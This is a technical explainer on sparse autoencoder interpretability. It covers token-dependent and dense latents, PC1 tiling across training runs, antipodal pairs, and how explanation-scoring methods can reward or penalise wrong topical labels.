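Ma and colleagues also calculated the share of each latent's total activation that came from its 30 strongest tokens. They described a latent as having high token dependency if this share was more than half. Depending on the model, layer and text, this applied to 30–78% of the candidates.

These percentages cover only the 100 latents per configuration that differed most between reasoning text and ordinary text, so they can't be applied to whole dictionaries. Selecting latents this way may favour those for the stock phrases of reasoning.

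High token dependency doesn't prove a topical label wrong. A beekeeping latent could get most of its activation from "bee", "hive", "honey" and a few other words because that is the vocabulary of beekeeping. A very rare latent that fires on fewer than 30 different tokens in the sample automatically scores 100%. The measure is useful for deciding which latents to test with edited text, but it can't replace the test.

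### Why sparse training favours tokens, and whether longer chunks help

The sparsity constraint may itself favour latents for single words. Ma and colleagues show this with a simplified model in which the activations for reasoning text have two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ represents a recurring cue, such as the word "wait". The vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents everything else about the reasoning, which varies from text to text and spreads randomly over $k-1$ other directions. An L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$ subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the size of the activation in each direction and sets any activation smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

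When $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, the cue keeps an activation of 0.7. If the rest of the reasoning spreads over 100 directions, a typical value in each is about 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.3, and less than 0.3% of the squared size remains. If it spreads over only four directions, the typical value is 0.5 and about 35% remains. So two parts of the same total size can keep very different shares of it, depending on how many directions they spread over.

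The model explains how a dictionary could keep the cue and lose the behaviour that goes with it, but it assumes that reasoning has no recurring patterns apart from the cue. If some patterns do recur, a large dictionary could learn a latent for each. The researchers present the model as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of training.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* also argues that encoding each token separately favours token-specific latents. Two remedies follow from this diagnosis. Dooms and Wilhelm add a table with one learned vector per vocabulary token, so that the latents no longer have to reconstruct the token itself:

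$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\,z + c + \mathbf{w}_{\text{token}}$$

In the resulting dictionaries, fewer than 5% of the latents fired on any single token given alone. The researchers also rated the complexity of 20 latents from each dictionary on a five-point scale, without knowing which dictionary each latent came from. For TopK autoencoders, the average rating rose from 1.7 to 3.0, though the researchers caution that the sample is small.

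The other remedy is to train on averages over chunks of text, as Wang and colleagues did. In a chunk of 128 tokens, one "wait" contributes only 1/128 of the average, while a topic can influence many tokens. They tested whether latents could detect backtracking (giving up a plan after meeting an obstacle) in passages rewritten without the words that usually signal it. The best chunk-level latent detected 66% of these passages, compared with less than 5% for either kind of token-level autoencoder.

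That is a large difference, but the rewrites were a harder test for the token-level latents because Wang and colleagues designed them around words that had activated those latents. They were an easier test for any chunk-level latent that relied on some other cue. Averaging also does little to remove formatting that runs through a whole chunk, such as indented code.

The instructions for the judge used to count high-level latents list exact tokens, fixed phrases, markup, punctuation and local syntax as surface rules, but not position, line length or token frequency. The judge could therefore count a position latent as high-level if its top examples share a subject.

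### Token frequency

A frequency latent would respond to how common a token is. If it activated most strongly on rare tokens, its top examples would contain technical terms, unusual names and foreign words, and "scientific terminology" would be a natural label.

There is little evidence that individual latents track token frequency. Dooms and Wilhelm found that the autoencoder for GPT-2 small reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones, and with fewer latents. This shows that frequency affects how a dictionary represents tokens, but not that any single latent's activation rises or falls with frequency.

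Token frequency could also make some latents look topical. Dooms and Wilhelm propose that the most common tokens get their own latents, while less common tokens share one with tokens of similar meaning. In their sample, "solved", "addressed" and "resolved" share a latent. The label "solving problems" would fit all three words, but it would be misleading if the latent ignored descriptions of solving a problem that used other words.

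To test for frequency, a checker first counts how often each token occurs in a large text sample, preferably one similar to the model's training data. The checker then averages the latent's activation for each token, so that "the" doesn't dominate the result. Comparing activation with frequency across all tokens isn't enough, because function words are common and most meaningful words are rare. The following table shows two idealized latents, with round numbers for frequency. The frequency latent's activation is 6 minus the base-10 logarithm of the frequency.

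| Token | Class | Uses per million tokens | Word-class latent | Frequency latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | function word | 50,000 | 0 | 1.3 |
| upon | function word | 100 | 0 | 4 |
| time | noun | 1,000 | 4 | 3 |
| larva | noun | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Both latents are weak on "the" and strong on "larva", so those two words can't separate them. "Upon" and "time" can, because "upon" is a rare function word and "time" is a common noun. The general version of this comparison estimates the effect of frequency within each word class:

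$$\bar{a}_v = \alpha_{c(v)} + \beta \log f_v + \varepsilon_v$$

Here $\bar{a}_v$ is the average activation on token $v$, $f_v$ is its frequency, $\alpha_{c(v)}$ is a separate constant for each word class, and $\varepsilon_v$ is the residual. With a base-10 logarithm, $\beta$ is zero for the word-class latent and −1 for the frequency latent. If $\beta$ is clearly different from zero but frequency explains little of the variation within each class, frequency has at most a minor influence.

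Even among words of the same class, frequency can be confused with topic, since rare nouns are often technical. To separate the two, a researcher can compare common and rare words from the same field, such as "doctor" and "haematologist", and then rare words from unrelated fields. A latent for medical language should respond to both medical words, while a frequency latent should respond to rare words from any field.

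Rare tokens are also usually hard to predict. "Larva" is much less surprising at its tenth appearance in an article than at its first, although its general frequency is the same. If the latent weakens with each repetition, it may be tracking surprise rather than frequency. Word length and the number of tokens per word can cause similar confusion, so even a clear trend with frequency doesn't support a reliable label without several of these comparisons.

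### Latents that affect the first letter of the next word

Some latents are easier to understand from their effect on the model's output than from the text that activates them. Sun and colleagues found latents that raise or lower the probability of a large set of tokens with the same initial letter. To find them, they multiplied each latent's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ by the vector $\mathbf{u}_v$ that the model uses to score token $v$ as a possible next token:

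$$s_v = \mathbf{u}_v \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$$

They then took the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring tokens for each latent, and selected latents for which at least 90% of either group began with the same character, ignoring spaces. In layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, 114 latents met this condition. Of these, 21 were dense, about a fifth of all dense latents in that layer. Latent 15287, for example, is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its 100 most affected tokens start with R.

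A latent that tracks words starting with a particular letter can fire on a token that doesn't contain that letter. In "The capital of Italy is", a latent for R might fire on "is" because the model predicts "Rome" next. If the next words in its top examples are "Reagan", "Republican" and "Russian", an explainer could label the latent "national politics".

If a snippet continues past the active token, a careful explainer might notice that many of the next words start with R. But the snippet contains only the word that came next, while the latent affects the probabilities of many possible words. Only a few percent of words in English text start with R, so a latent active on 16% of tokens must usually fire before words that start with other letters. If the latent makes R words less likely, the snippets are even less helpful, because those words usually don't appear.

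You can look for this signal in the lists of raised and lowered tokens on a latent's Neuronpedia page. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) automates similar checks by measuring how often a latent's top tokens share a pattern of capitals, begin with a space or have the same first few letters. By default it compares three letters, so it misses latents whose tokens share only the first letter, such as "RI", "RS" and "rb". Comparing only the first letter, after removing spaces and ignoring capitals, would find them.

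These scores are most reliable in the last layer. Later layers can change the effect of an earlier layer's latent, so its direct score may not match its effect on the output. The 90% rule also doesn't measure the size of the effect. Removing the latent's contribution and measuring the change in the probability of R words tests both whether the direct score matches the effect on the output and how large that effect is.

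### Latents tied to output entropy

Other latents are related to how certain the model is about the next token. Output entropy measures this uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely.

A latent can change the entropy of the model's next-token prediction without favouring any particular word. Sun and colleagues examined directions in the activations that have almost no direct effect on token scores. Before the model calculates those scores, a step called RMSNorm rescales the activations by their overall size. If a latent adds to the size in one of these directions, the rescaling shrinks everything else. For example, suppose the activations have a component of 3 that affects the scores. Adding a component of 4 in a direction that doesn't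 affect them raises the total length from 3 to 5, so the rescaling shrinks the first component to 60% of what it would have been. If two possible tokens had scores of 3 and 0, they now have 1.8 and 0, and the probability of the first falls from 95% to 86%.

In layer 25, only 0.4% of latents, about 65, had more than a small part of their encoder direction in this region. Three quarters of these were dense, accounting for 40% of the layer's dense latents. The combined activation of latents 13748 and 14325, an antipodal pair, correlated strongly with output entropy.

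Entropy is high at many places in texts on every subject. A snippet shows the words but not the probabilities that the model assigned to them, so an explainer has no clear pattern to describe. Names and the first words of sentences are often hard to predict, so a label such as "introducing a new person" could seem to fit the top examples. The lists of raised and lowered tokens don't help either. Sun and colleagues found that these lists mostly contained tokens that were rare in the model's training data, with no readable pattern.

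The checker therefore has to calculate the entropy at every token and compare it with the latent's activation. A correlation alone isn't conclusive, because entropy varies with word class and position too. Sun and colleagues also removed the information along each latent's direction and measured how the entropy changed. Some of these latents, notably latent 14325, had a much larger effect than 50 randomly chosen ones. The effect became much smaller when the researchers kept the rescaling factor fixed, which supports the explanation that the latent works through the rescaling.

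Random latents are a weak control, though. The directions that barely affect token scores account for much of the activations' total size, so removing one may change the activations more than removing an average direction. A fairer control would remove the same amount of activation along directions unrelated to entropy. Some latents whose directions barely affect token scores also had almost no effect on entropy, so a latent's direction alone doesn't justify calling it an entropy latent.

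## Deciding whether a dense latent is a stable signal

A checker can show that a label predicts a latent's activations badly without knowing what the latent does. Calling the label a mistake also implies that a correct label exists. If a dense latent responds to position in the sentence, "football" is a mistake. But the latent may instead be one of an arbitrary set of pieces that the autoencoder uses to reconstruct the model's activations, and a second training run might produce a different set. In that case, "start of a sentence" would be no more correct than "football". A checker therefore needs evidence that a dense latent has a definite function before using it as an example of a mislabeled latent.

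Sun and colleagues argue that dense latents reflect real signals that the language model carries on most tokens. Delisle and Tan found that in many models, the latents that seem to matter most for predictions are accidents of the training run. These findings are compatible, but they require different checks.

### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

If the training procedure itself creates dense latents, it should create them again even after the directions they use are gone. Sun and colleagues tested this on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a TopK autoencoder on a billion tokens of web text, picked out its dense latents and took the subspace that these latents span, meaning every direction one can build by mixing theirs. They then removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left:

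$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - UU^\top\mathbf{x}$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. For comparison, they trained a third autoencoder after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents. They did this for autoencoders with 16,384 latents and again for autoencoders with 32,768.

The new autoencoders learned hardly any dense latents when the dense subspace was removed, but about as many as before when the sparse subspace was removed instead. So dense latents come from the activations, not from a tendency of training to produce a fixed number of them whatever the input.

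The control matches the number of latents removed, though, not the amount of variance removed. Dense latents fire on far more tokens than sparse ones, so the dense subspace probably held much more of the total variance. A stricter control would remove sparse latents until the same amount of variance was gone. The experiment also covers only the last layer, where many of the dense latents affect the next token's first letter or the output entropy. Position latents in layer 5 might behave differently.

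Two further results also suggest that dense latents are a stable signal. First, their number levelled off within about 100,000 training steps, so they are not just leftovers from too little training, although a permanently stuck optimizer would produce the same plateau. Second, the dense subspace persists from layer to layer. Sun and colleagues took the latents with a density above 20% in each Gemma Scope dictionary and measured the angles between the subspaces they span, where 0° means identical and 90° means unrelated. Layers 0 to 4 largely share one subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ from both. Each dictionary was trained separately, so this comparison is a rough test of whether the subspace recurs.

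Random sets of 100 sparse latents gave angles near 90°, but this comparison is limited evidence because two random draws of 100 from about 16,000 latents would contain few matching pairs, even if every latent had a counterpart in the next layer.

### Antipodal pairs

Most of the densest latents have a partner pointing the opposite way. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\big[\cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)\cdot\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\big]$$

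Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ are the encoder and decoder directions of latent $i$. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If the best partner has cosines of −0.95 and −0.96, the score is 0.91. Two nearly identical latents would also score high, because the product of two positive cosines is also positive, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates.

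The score rises strongly with density, and most dense latents, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens, score above 0.9. The trend held for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B and for both TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries.

An antipodal pair of latents is a sensible way to represent a single line, because a latent's activation cannot be negative. If a signal varies above and below its average, one latent can represent only one side, so a second latent pointing in the opposite direction has to represent the other. Together they may be active on nearly every token.

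But the score doesn't show whether the line means anything. A pair would form along any direction with enough variation on both sides, including one that an autoencoder had arrived at arbitrarily.

### Density as a training choice

The number of dense latents also depends on the dictionary's size and how many latents are active per token. Gao and colleagues trained a GPT-2 dictionary with 2,048 latents, 512 of them active at every token. The average density is therefore 25% whatever signals GPT-2 contains, so it isn't evidence that the model has 2,000 signals that are each present on a quarter of all tokens.

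Training can also push density down. In a 2025 note, Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith described a penalty in the training loss to remove high-frequency latents from JumpReLU autoencoders. Sun and colleagues, including Rajamanoharan, call such penalties ad hoc and see their own results as a challenge to them.

Even if a penalty removed dense latents, that would not show whether they tracked a stable signal, because the penalty leaves the language model's activations unchanged. The autoencoder can leave the signal out of its reconstruction or divide it among rarer latents. A direction that is active on half of all tokens could become ten latents with a density of 5% each, none of them dense by the usual cutoff. The important questions are how much the penalty increases reconstruction error and whether the new latents are easier to explain than the old ones. Someone checking labels may still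 find position signals, split among rarer latents, in a dictionary with few dense latents.

Sun and colleagues say the nature of dense latents was an open question before their work. Along with the note on penalties, they cite a 2025 note by Brian Chen and Josh Batson, "Interpretable dense features". Chen and Batson's note is part of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection that Anthropic asks readers to treat like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting, so it should carry less weight than the retraining experiment.

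### When one direction holds most of the variance

The strongest evidence that some latents are arbitrary comes from models with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few activation dimensions at a few tokens, often including the first. They are tied to attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever the text is about. These values can be so large that most of the activation variance lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

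Delisle and Tan trained TopK autoencoders with 64 active latents per token, usually five autoencoders per model. The five differed in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. They counted a latent as recurring if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a decoder direction from another run. They also ranked the latents by importance, defined as how much worse the model's predictions become when that latent is set to zero.

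In GPT-2, the most important latents recurred less often across runs than latents picked at random. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. One would expect the opposite, since the model and the data should pin down important latents better. Results were similar in four other models, three from the Pythia family and one from Qwen.

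Sorting the latents by how closely they align with PC1 explains the pattern. Delisle and Tan measure alignment by the squared cosine between a latent's decoder direction and PC1:

- Below about 0.01, latents recur at the normal rate for the dictionary.
- At intermediate alignment, almost none recur (0% to 2.6%). Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles, because together they cover PC1. Each model has between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of its active dictionary.
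- Above 0.6, latents recur in every run, but only five of the ten dictionaries contain any, and never more than two.

PC1 itself is real, and the models depend on it. Replacing GPT-2's PC1 component with its overall average raises the prediction loss from 3.93 to 4.73. Replacing it with the average for the same token position brings the loss back to 3.93, so position accounts for nearly all of what PC1 contributes to GPT-2's predictions. Leaving out the first token reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4%. "First token of the text" would therefore be a fair description of what GPT-2's tiles do as a group, though this doesn't show that any one tile has its own function.

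### How the pieces cancel

A simplified case shows why training has so many equally good options. Suppose a token's activations consist only of a component of size $a$ along PC1, whose direction is $\mathbf{v}$. One latent pointing along $\mathbf{v}$ could reconstruct it. So could two latents that lean away from $\mathbf{v}$ in opposite directions:

$$\mathbf{d}_\pm = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} \pm \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}$$

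Here $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$. If both latents have an activation of $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the parts along $\mathbf{u}$ cancel and the sum is exactly $a\mathbf{v}$.

If $a = 100$ and $\cos\theta = 0.2$, each latent has an activation of 250 and contributes 50 along PC1. One latent also contributes 245 along $\mathbf{u}$ and the other −245, so these components cancel. Removing one latent removes 50 along PC1 and leaves the other's component along $\mathbf{u}$ uncancelled, which gives a squared error of 62,500. Removing both gives a squared error of only 10,000. A single latent can thus look very important because removing it exposes the error from its partner's component along $\mathbf{u}$.

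The choice of $\mathbf{u}$ makes no difference to the reconstruction. A second run could use a direction perpendicular to both $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ in place of $\mathbf{u}$, and its latents would have a cosine of 0.04 with those of the first run. TopK does not favor either solution, or the single latent along $\mathbf{v}$, as long as each fits within the 64 active latents.

An L1 penalty is lower for the single aligned latent, which needs an activation of only 100, than for the two leaning latents, whose activations total 500. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Dictionaries trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty had recurrence rates of at least 95% in all eight models they compared.

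The same construction exposes a weakness of the antipodality score. Handling negative values of $a$ as well requires two more latents, $-\mathbf{d}_+$ and $-\mathbf{d}_-$, with reversed encoder directions. Each of the four then has the maximum antipodality score of 1, even though $\mathbf{u}$ is arbitrary.

Real activations contain much more than PC1, so the proof alone doesn't show that trained dictionaries work this way. Delisle and Tan therefore measured cancellation directly. For a group of latents leaning towards PC1, they compared the summed squares of the latents' separate contributions outside PC1 with the square of their combined contribution. The ratio should be near 1 if nothing cancels, as it was for random groups of latents. For the PC1-leaning group, it was about 457 in the Qwen model and 1.9 in Gemma 2 9B.

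In another test, removing only the part of each important latent that lies outside PC1 reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in four affected models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of an ordinary latent's contribution lies outside PC1 anyway. In the Gemma models, where few of the important latents are tiles, the figure was slightly over 100%.

The tiles also aren't freely interchangeable once the rest of the dictionary has formed. Delisle and Tan restarted the PC1-leaning group from random values 40 times, holding the other latents fixed, and no restart came within 1% of the original group's reconstruction error after the same number of steps. Training seems to settle on an arbitrary set of tiles early, and the other latents then adapt to it.

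### Removing PC1 before training, or excluding latents afterwards

If PC1 causes the problem, one remedy is to remove it from the autoencoder's input. Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 component from every activation and train the autoencoder on the rest, so it has no PC1 component to tile with latents. They add the component back to the reconstruction before passing it to the language model, which still needs that signal.

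This requires a new dictionary, and most people who check labels work with a published one. A simpler remedy is to keep the existing dictionary and exclude every latent with a PC1 alignment of 0.01 or more from the importance ranking. An alignment of 0.01 is a cosine of only 0.1, but the rule excludes just 0.7% to 3.9% of latents.

The table gives the percentage of latents that recur in another run, as measured by Delisle and Tan.

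| Model | PC1 share of variance | All latents | Top 50 by importance | Top 50, PC1 removed before training | Top 50, aligned latents excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 99.5% | 95% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 47% | 5.5% | 73% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 63% | 6% | 92% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 58% | 87% | 93.5% | 96% |
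| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 58% | 92% | 94.5% | 92% |

The exclusion does about as well as retraining. It also drops the few latents that lie almost exactly along PC1 and recur every time. Dropping them hardly affects a ranking, but it means that exclusion doesn't prove a particular latent is arbitrary.

The excluded latents were also of little use for changing the model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan took pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural and copied the values of five important latents from one to the other, to test whether the model would switch between "is" and "are". With latents from the original top 50, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After the exclusion, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate was about 65% both before and after the exclusion.

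Part of the GPT-2 result depends on setting latents to zero, which is a harsh test. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each nonzero activation with another value from the same latent's usual range, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any repair. The figure was 52% for Qwen and 27.5% for Pythia-1.4B, so the problem remains in those models, but an importance ranking depends on how one measures importance.

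### Important latents are not the same as dense latents

The GPT-2 result ranks latents by importance, and a latent can be very important while firing on few tokens, so the result doesn't show that dense latents fail to recur. In GPT-2, 1.4% of tokens have unusually large activations. At those tokens, about 63 of the 64 active latents have a PC1 alignment of at least 0.01, compared with about three at all other tokens. The dictionary has about 67 such latents, so their average density is roughly 5%, below the usual cutoff for a dense latent.

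In the Qwen model, by contrast, about 27 of the roughly 106 PC1-aligned latents are active even at ordinary tokens, so the group's average density is roughly 26%. A search for dense latents in that dictionary would probably find many of these latents, and any label for them, topical or not, would describe something that arose by chance from the random seed.

Gemma 2 is largely unaffected. Its dictionaries also contain tiles, but they don't dominate the importance ranking. Excluding the special tokens that mark the start of a text lowers PC1's share of the variance in the 2B model to about 15%. This is reassuring because much of the evidence on position, word-class and context-binding latents comes from Gemma 2 2B. Sun and colleagues did find an antipodal pair that reconstructs most of PC1, and it persisted across layer 12 dictionaries of different sizes and sparsity levels. Other dense latents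 had little to do with PC1. The pair seems stable, but Sun and colleagues could not say what it responds to.

Preprocessing can also remove the problem. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI scaled every token's activations to the same length before training their GPT-2 dictionaries, and PC1 holds only about 3% of the variance in the scaled activations. The 47 out of 50 figure comes from autoencoders trained on unscaled activations, so it may not apply to their dictionaries. PC1's share of the variance also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it is 93% in the middle layer but 11% in the last, where 96% of the top 50 latents recur without any repair.

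### A real subspace with arbitrary latents

The retraining experiment removed the whole dense subspace at once, so its result is evidence about the subspace as a whole but doesn't show which latents span it. A dictionary can represent two dense signals, such as sentence position and word class, equally well with one latent for each or with two latents that mix them. Removing the plane that contains both signals' directions would eliminate the dense latents in either case.

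Delisle and Tan's measurements broadly fit this picture. They compared the subspaces spanned by PC1-leaning latents in different runs, using a score that is 1 for identical subspaces. The Qwen dictionaries scored 0.36, against 0.04 for random subspaces of the same size. In GPT-2, the score was 0.68 against 0.59. The subspaces agree more than they would by chance, but they are far from identical, and the margin in GPT-2 is small.

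This also limits what we can conclude from recurrence. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45°, the same as between a latent that tracks only position and one that mixes position and word class equally. These two latents would count as a match even though they need different labels.

### Four checks for a single latent

No single measurement separates stable latents from arbitrary ones, but these four together will catch most of the problems described so far.

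1. **PC1 alignment.** Compute PC1 at the latent's own layer, with the same scaling and excluded tokens as in the dictionary's training. If PC1 holds more than about 90% of the variance and the latent's alignment is between 0.01 and 0.6, it is probably a tile and makes a poor test case. Above 0.6 it is probably stable, but likely to track the sheer size of the activations.

2. **Recurrence.** Look for the latent in dictionaries trained with other seeds. If there are none, dictionaries of other sizes for the same layer are a reasonable substitute. One failure means little, since only about half of all latents recur in a typical pair of runs. For a match, compare the activations on the same text as well as the directions. The two densest latents in OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, which track position, pass this check easily because they appeared in every dictionary.

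3. **Antipodal partner.** If the latent has one, test the pair as a single signal by subtracting one activation from the other, and count it as one test case. A label such as "late in the sentence" may describe half of a line whose other half is "early in the sentence".

4. **Causal effect.** Remove the latent alone, then the pair, then any group of latents that share its direction. If removing one latent does more harm than removing the group, the harm comes from broken cancellation and reveals little about the latent's function. The control should remove an equal amount of activation, which random latents often don't. A good result is a specific effect that the proposed rule predicts, such as the change in output entropy after removing latent 14325.

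A latent can pass all four and still have no known function, like the PC1 pair in Gemma. Sun and colleagues report explaining less than half of the dense latents they studied, and suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse signals. A checker can still show that a topical label predicts such a latent's activations poorly, but it cannot supply the correct explanation that a test case needs.

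## How explanation scores treat a wrong topical label

Many published labels come with a score, but a false label can score well if it fits the active snippets and few of the inactive ones. The snippets can also leave out what a true label refers to, and that label may then score badly.

### Detection on the invented latent

The invented latent fires on the first 20 tokens of a document, but its label is "names" because names fill its top examples. Suppose the test text is an encyclopedia in which 80% of openings contain a name, instead of the 30% assumed earlier, and 30% of random snippets from later in the articles contain one too. A scorer that goes by the label calls a snippet active whenever it contains a name. It is then right about 80% of the active snippets and 70% of the inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is

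$$\frac{0.80+0.70}{2}=0.75$$

The table compares this result with other choices of snippets and with the true label, "first 20 tokens of a document".

| Active snippets | Inactive snippets | "Names" | True label, position hidden | True label, position shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random openings | Random snippets | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Top examples | Random snippets | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Random openings | Mid-document snippets with names | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

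The true label scores 0.50 when the snippets don't show where they came from. If the scorer marks a share $q$ of the openings as active, it will mark about the same share of the other snippets as active. Its accuracy is then $q$ on the openings and about $1-q$ on the others, which averages to about 0.50. A real scorer might do slightly better, because encyclopedia openings tend to read like introductions.

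A score of 0.50 is about what a label from a different latent gets. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, swapped labels between latents and measured an average balanced accuracy of 0.504. A pipeline that discards low-scoring labels would therefore discard the true label. If it drafted several labels and kept the highest-scoring one, it would keep "names".

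Using top examples as the active snippets raises the false label's score to 0.85, because all of them contain names. The distortion is worse when names are no more common in openings than elsewhere. If 30% of openings and 30% of other snippets contain names, the "names" label scores 0.50, as it should, when the active snippets are random openings, but still scores 0.85 when they are top examples.

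With name-filled snippets as negatives, the false label's score falls to 0.40, below chance, because the scorer now classifies every inactive snippet as active. This is enough to reject "names", but the true label still scores only 0.50, so the test doesn't help identify it. Adding more snippets of the same kind doesn't help, because with 100 active and 100 inactive snippets the standard error of the 0.75 score is already only about 0.03.

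### Simulation, fuzzing and generation

Detection requires one answer per snippet, so a label can succeed by explaining a single token. Simulation, which Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2's neurons, requires a prediction at every token. In Han and colleagues' version, a language model reads the explanation and a snippet, then assigns probabilities to the activation levels 0 to 10 at each token. The prediction is the probability-weighted average level, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

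Simulation gives fairer scores for the invented latent. Suppose the test uses equal numbers of 32-token openings and mid-document snippets, with names as common as before. Each name is two tokens long and falls within the snippet's first 20 tokens. The label "names" then predicts activity on at most two of the 20 active tokens in an opening, and its correlation with the real activations is about 0.17. The true label gets about 0.52 if the simulator treats the start of every snippet as the start of a document, because its predictions are then wrong only on the mid-document snippets. This advantage disappears if the pipeline cuts snippets at random places, since the start of a snippet then doesn't indicate the start of a document.

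In fuzzing, the scorer receives snippets with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. For the invented latent, a correctly marked opening has 20 marked tokens in a row, including words such as "was" and "the". A strict scorer would reject nearly every snippet because most of the marked tokens aren't names, and would score close to 0.50. A lenient one would accept any snippet with a name among the marks and could score 0.75, as in detection. The pattern of marks also helps the true label if the wrong marks are scattered and the snippet starts at the beginning of the document. If the pipeline marks only the strongest token, that token is a name in every opening that has one, so the false label again appears correct.

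In generation scoring, a language model writes new text from the explanation, and the researcher runs that text through the original model to see whether the latent fires. Han and colleagues count a sentence as a success if the latent's highest activation on it exceeds half the maximum in the top ten examples.

Generation scoring is a demanding test of a topical label on a token-identity latent. If a latent responds only to the word "recipe", the label "cooking" will produce many sentences that don't activate it. But generation scoring can't expose a wrong topical label on the invented latent. Each generated sentence stands alone at the beginning of the input, so the latent's activation reaches at least 10, above the threshold of 5.25. "Names", "football" and "tax law" would all get a perfect score. A latent that is active only after 500 tokens would not activate on any short sentence, so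 even a correct explanation would score zero unless the generator wrote a long text.

A control used by De Schamphelaere and colleagues exposes the first problem. They compared each latent's response to text written for it with its response to text written for other latents, and 91% of about 2,000 latents responded more strongly to their own text. The invented latent would respond almost equally to both, which would show that its success rate has nothing to do with the label. Placing the generated text in the middle of a longer document would also show this.

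### Scores for models that have learned nothing

If a score measured how well a label describes something the language model has learned, it should be much lower for a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on each original model and on several altered versions:

- the model before any training
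- a model whose weights were random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- a model with random weights everywhere except in the layers that convert tokens to activations and back
- as a control, the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's input vector

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B explain them, and used the same model to score the explanations in a fuzzing test. In the control, the same word has a different vector every time it appears, so no label should work.

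The scores for the trained and randomized models were much closer to each other than to the control's, so a good fuzzing score is weak evidence that a latent reflects anything the model learned.

It doesn't follow that the labels for the randomized models were wrong. A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a latent for "recipe", and "the word recipe" is then a correct label. To see how far this explained the result, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens:

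$$H=-\sum_v q_v\log q_v$$

Here $q_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation in its top examples that falls on token $v$. A latent that is active only on "recipe" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activation is spread evenly over 20 tokens has an entropy of $\log 20$, or about 3.0. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, which suggests that later latents depend less on particular words. It was generally lower in the randomized models and did not rise in this way. The fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference.

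Low entropy is a useful warning that a latent with a topical label may respond only to one word. But high entropy is not evidence that a latent tracks a topic. The invented latent fires on whatever words open a document, so its activation is spread over many tokens and its entropy is high. The control with noise as input also had consistently high entropy. Heap and colleagues say that the measure doesn't directly capture how abstract a latent is.

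### Scores before and after removing PC1

Delisle and Tan tested whether removing PC1 before training also improves the explanations. For each of eight models, they took one middle-layer autoencoder trained with PC1 and one trained without it. From each autoencoder, they selected the 100 latents whose removal most harmed the model's predictions and 100 random ones.

The explainer received up to ten top examples and five more from each quarter of the activation range. The scorer then judged up to 50 active and 50 inactive snippets from other articles, and the researchers calculated the AUROC from the scorer's log odds of "yes" over "no". They also ran a version with hard negatives, snippets in which the latent was inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction was active. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B alternated as explainer and scorer.

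The table gives the average AUROC of the 100 most important latents before and after the removal of PC1.

| Model | Random negatives, Qwen explains | Random negatives, Mistral explains | Hard negatives, Qwen explains | Hard negatives, Mistral explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 → 0.727 | 0.665 → 0.715 | 0.411 → 0.633 | 0.629 → 0.619 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 → 0.732 | 0.669 → 0.743 | 0.475 → 0.621 | 0.554 → 0.631 |
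| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 → 0.722 | 0.586 → 0.699 | 0.509 → 0.629 | 0.625 → 0.621 |
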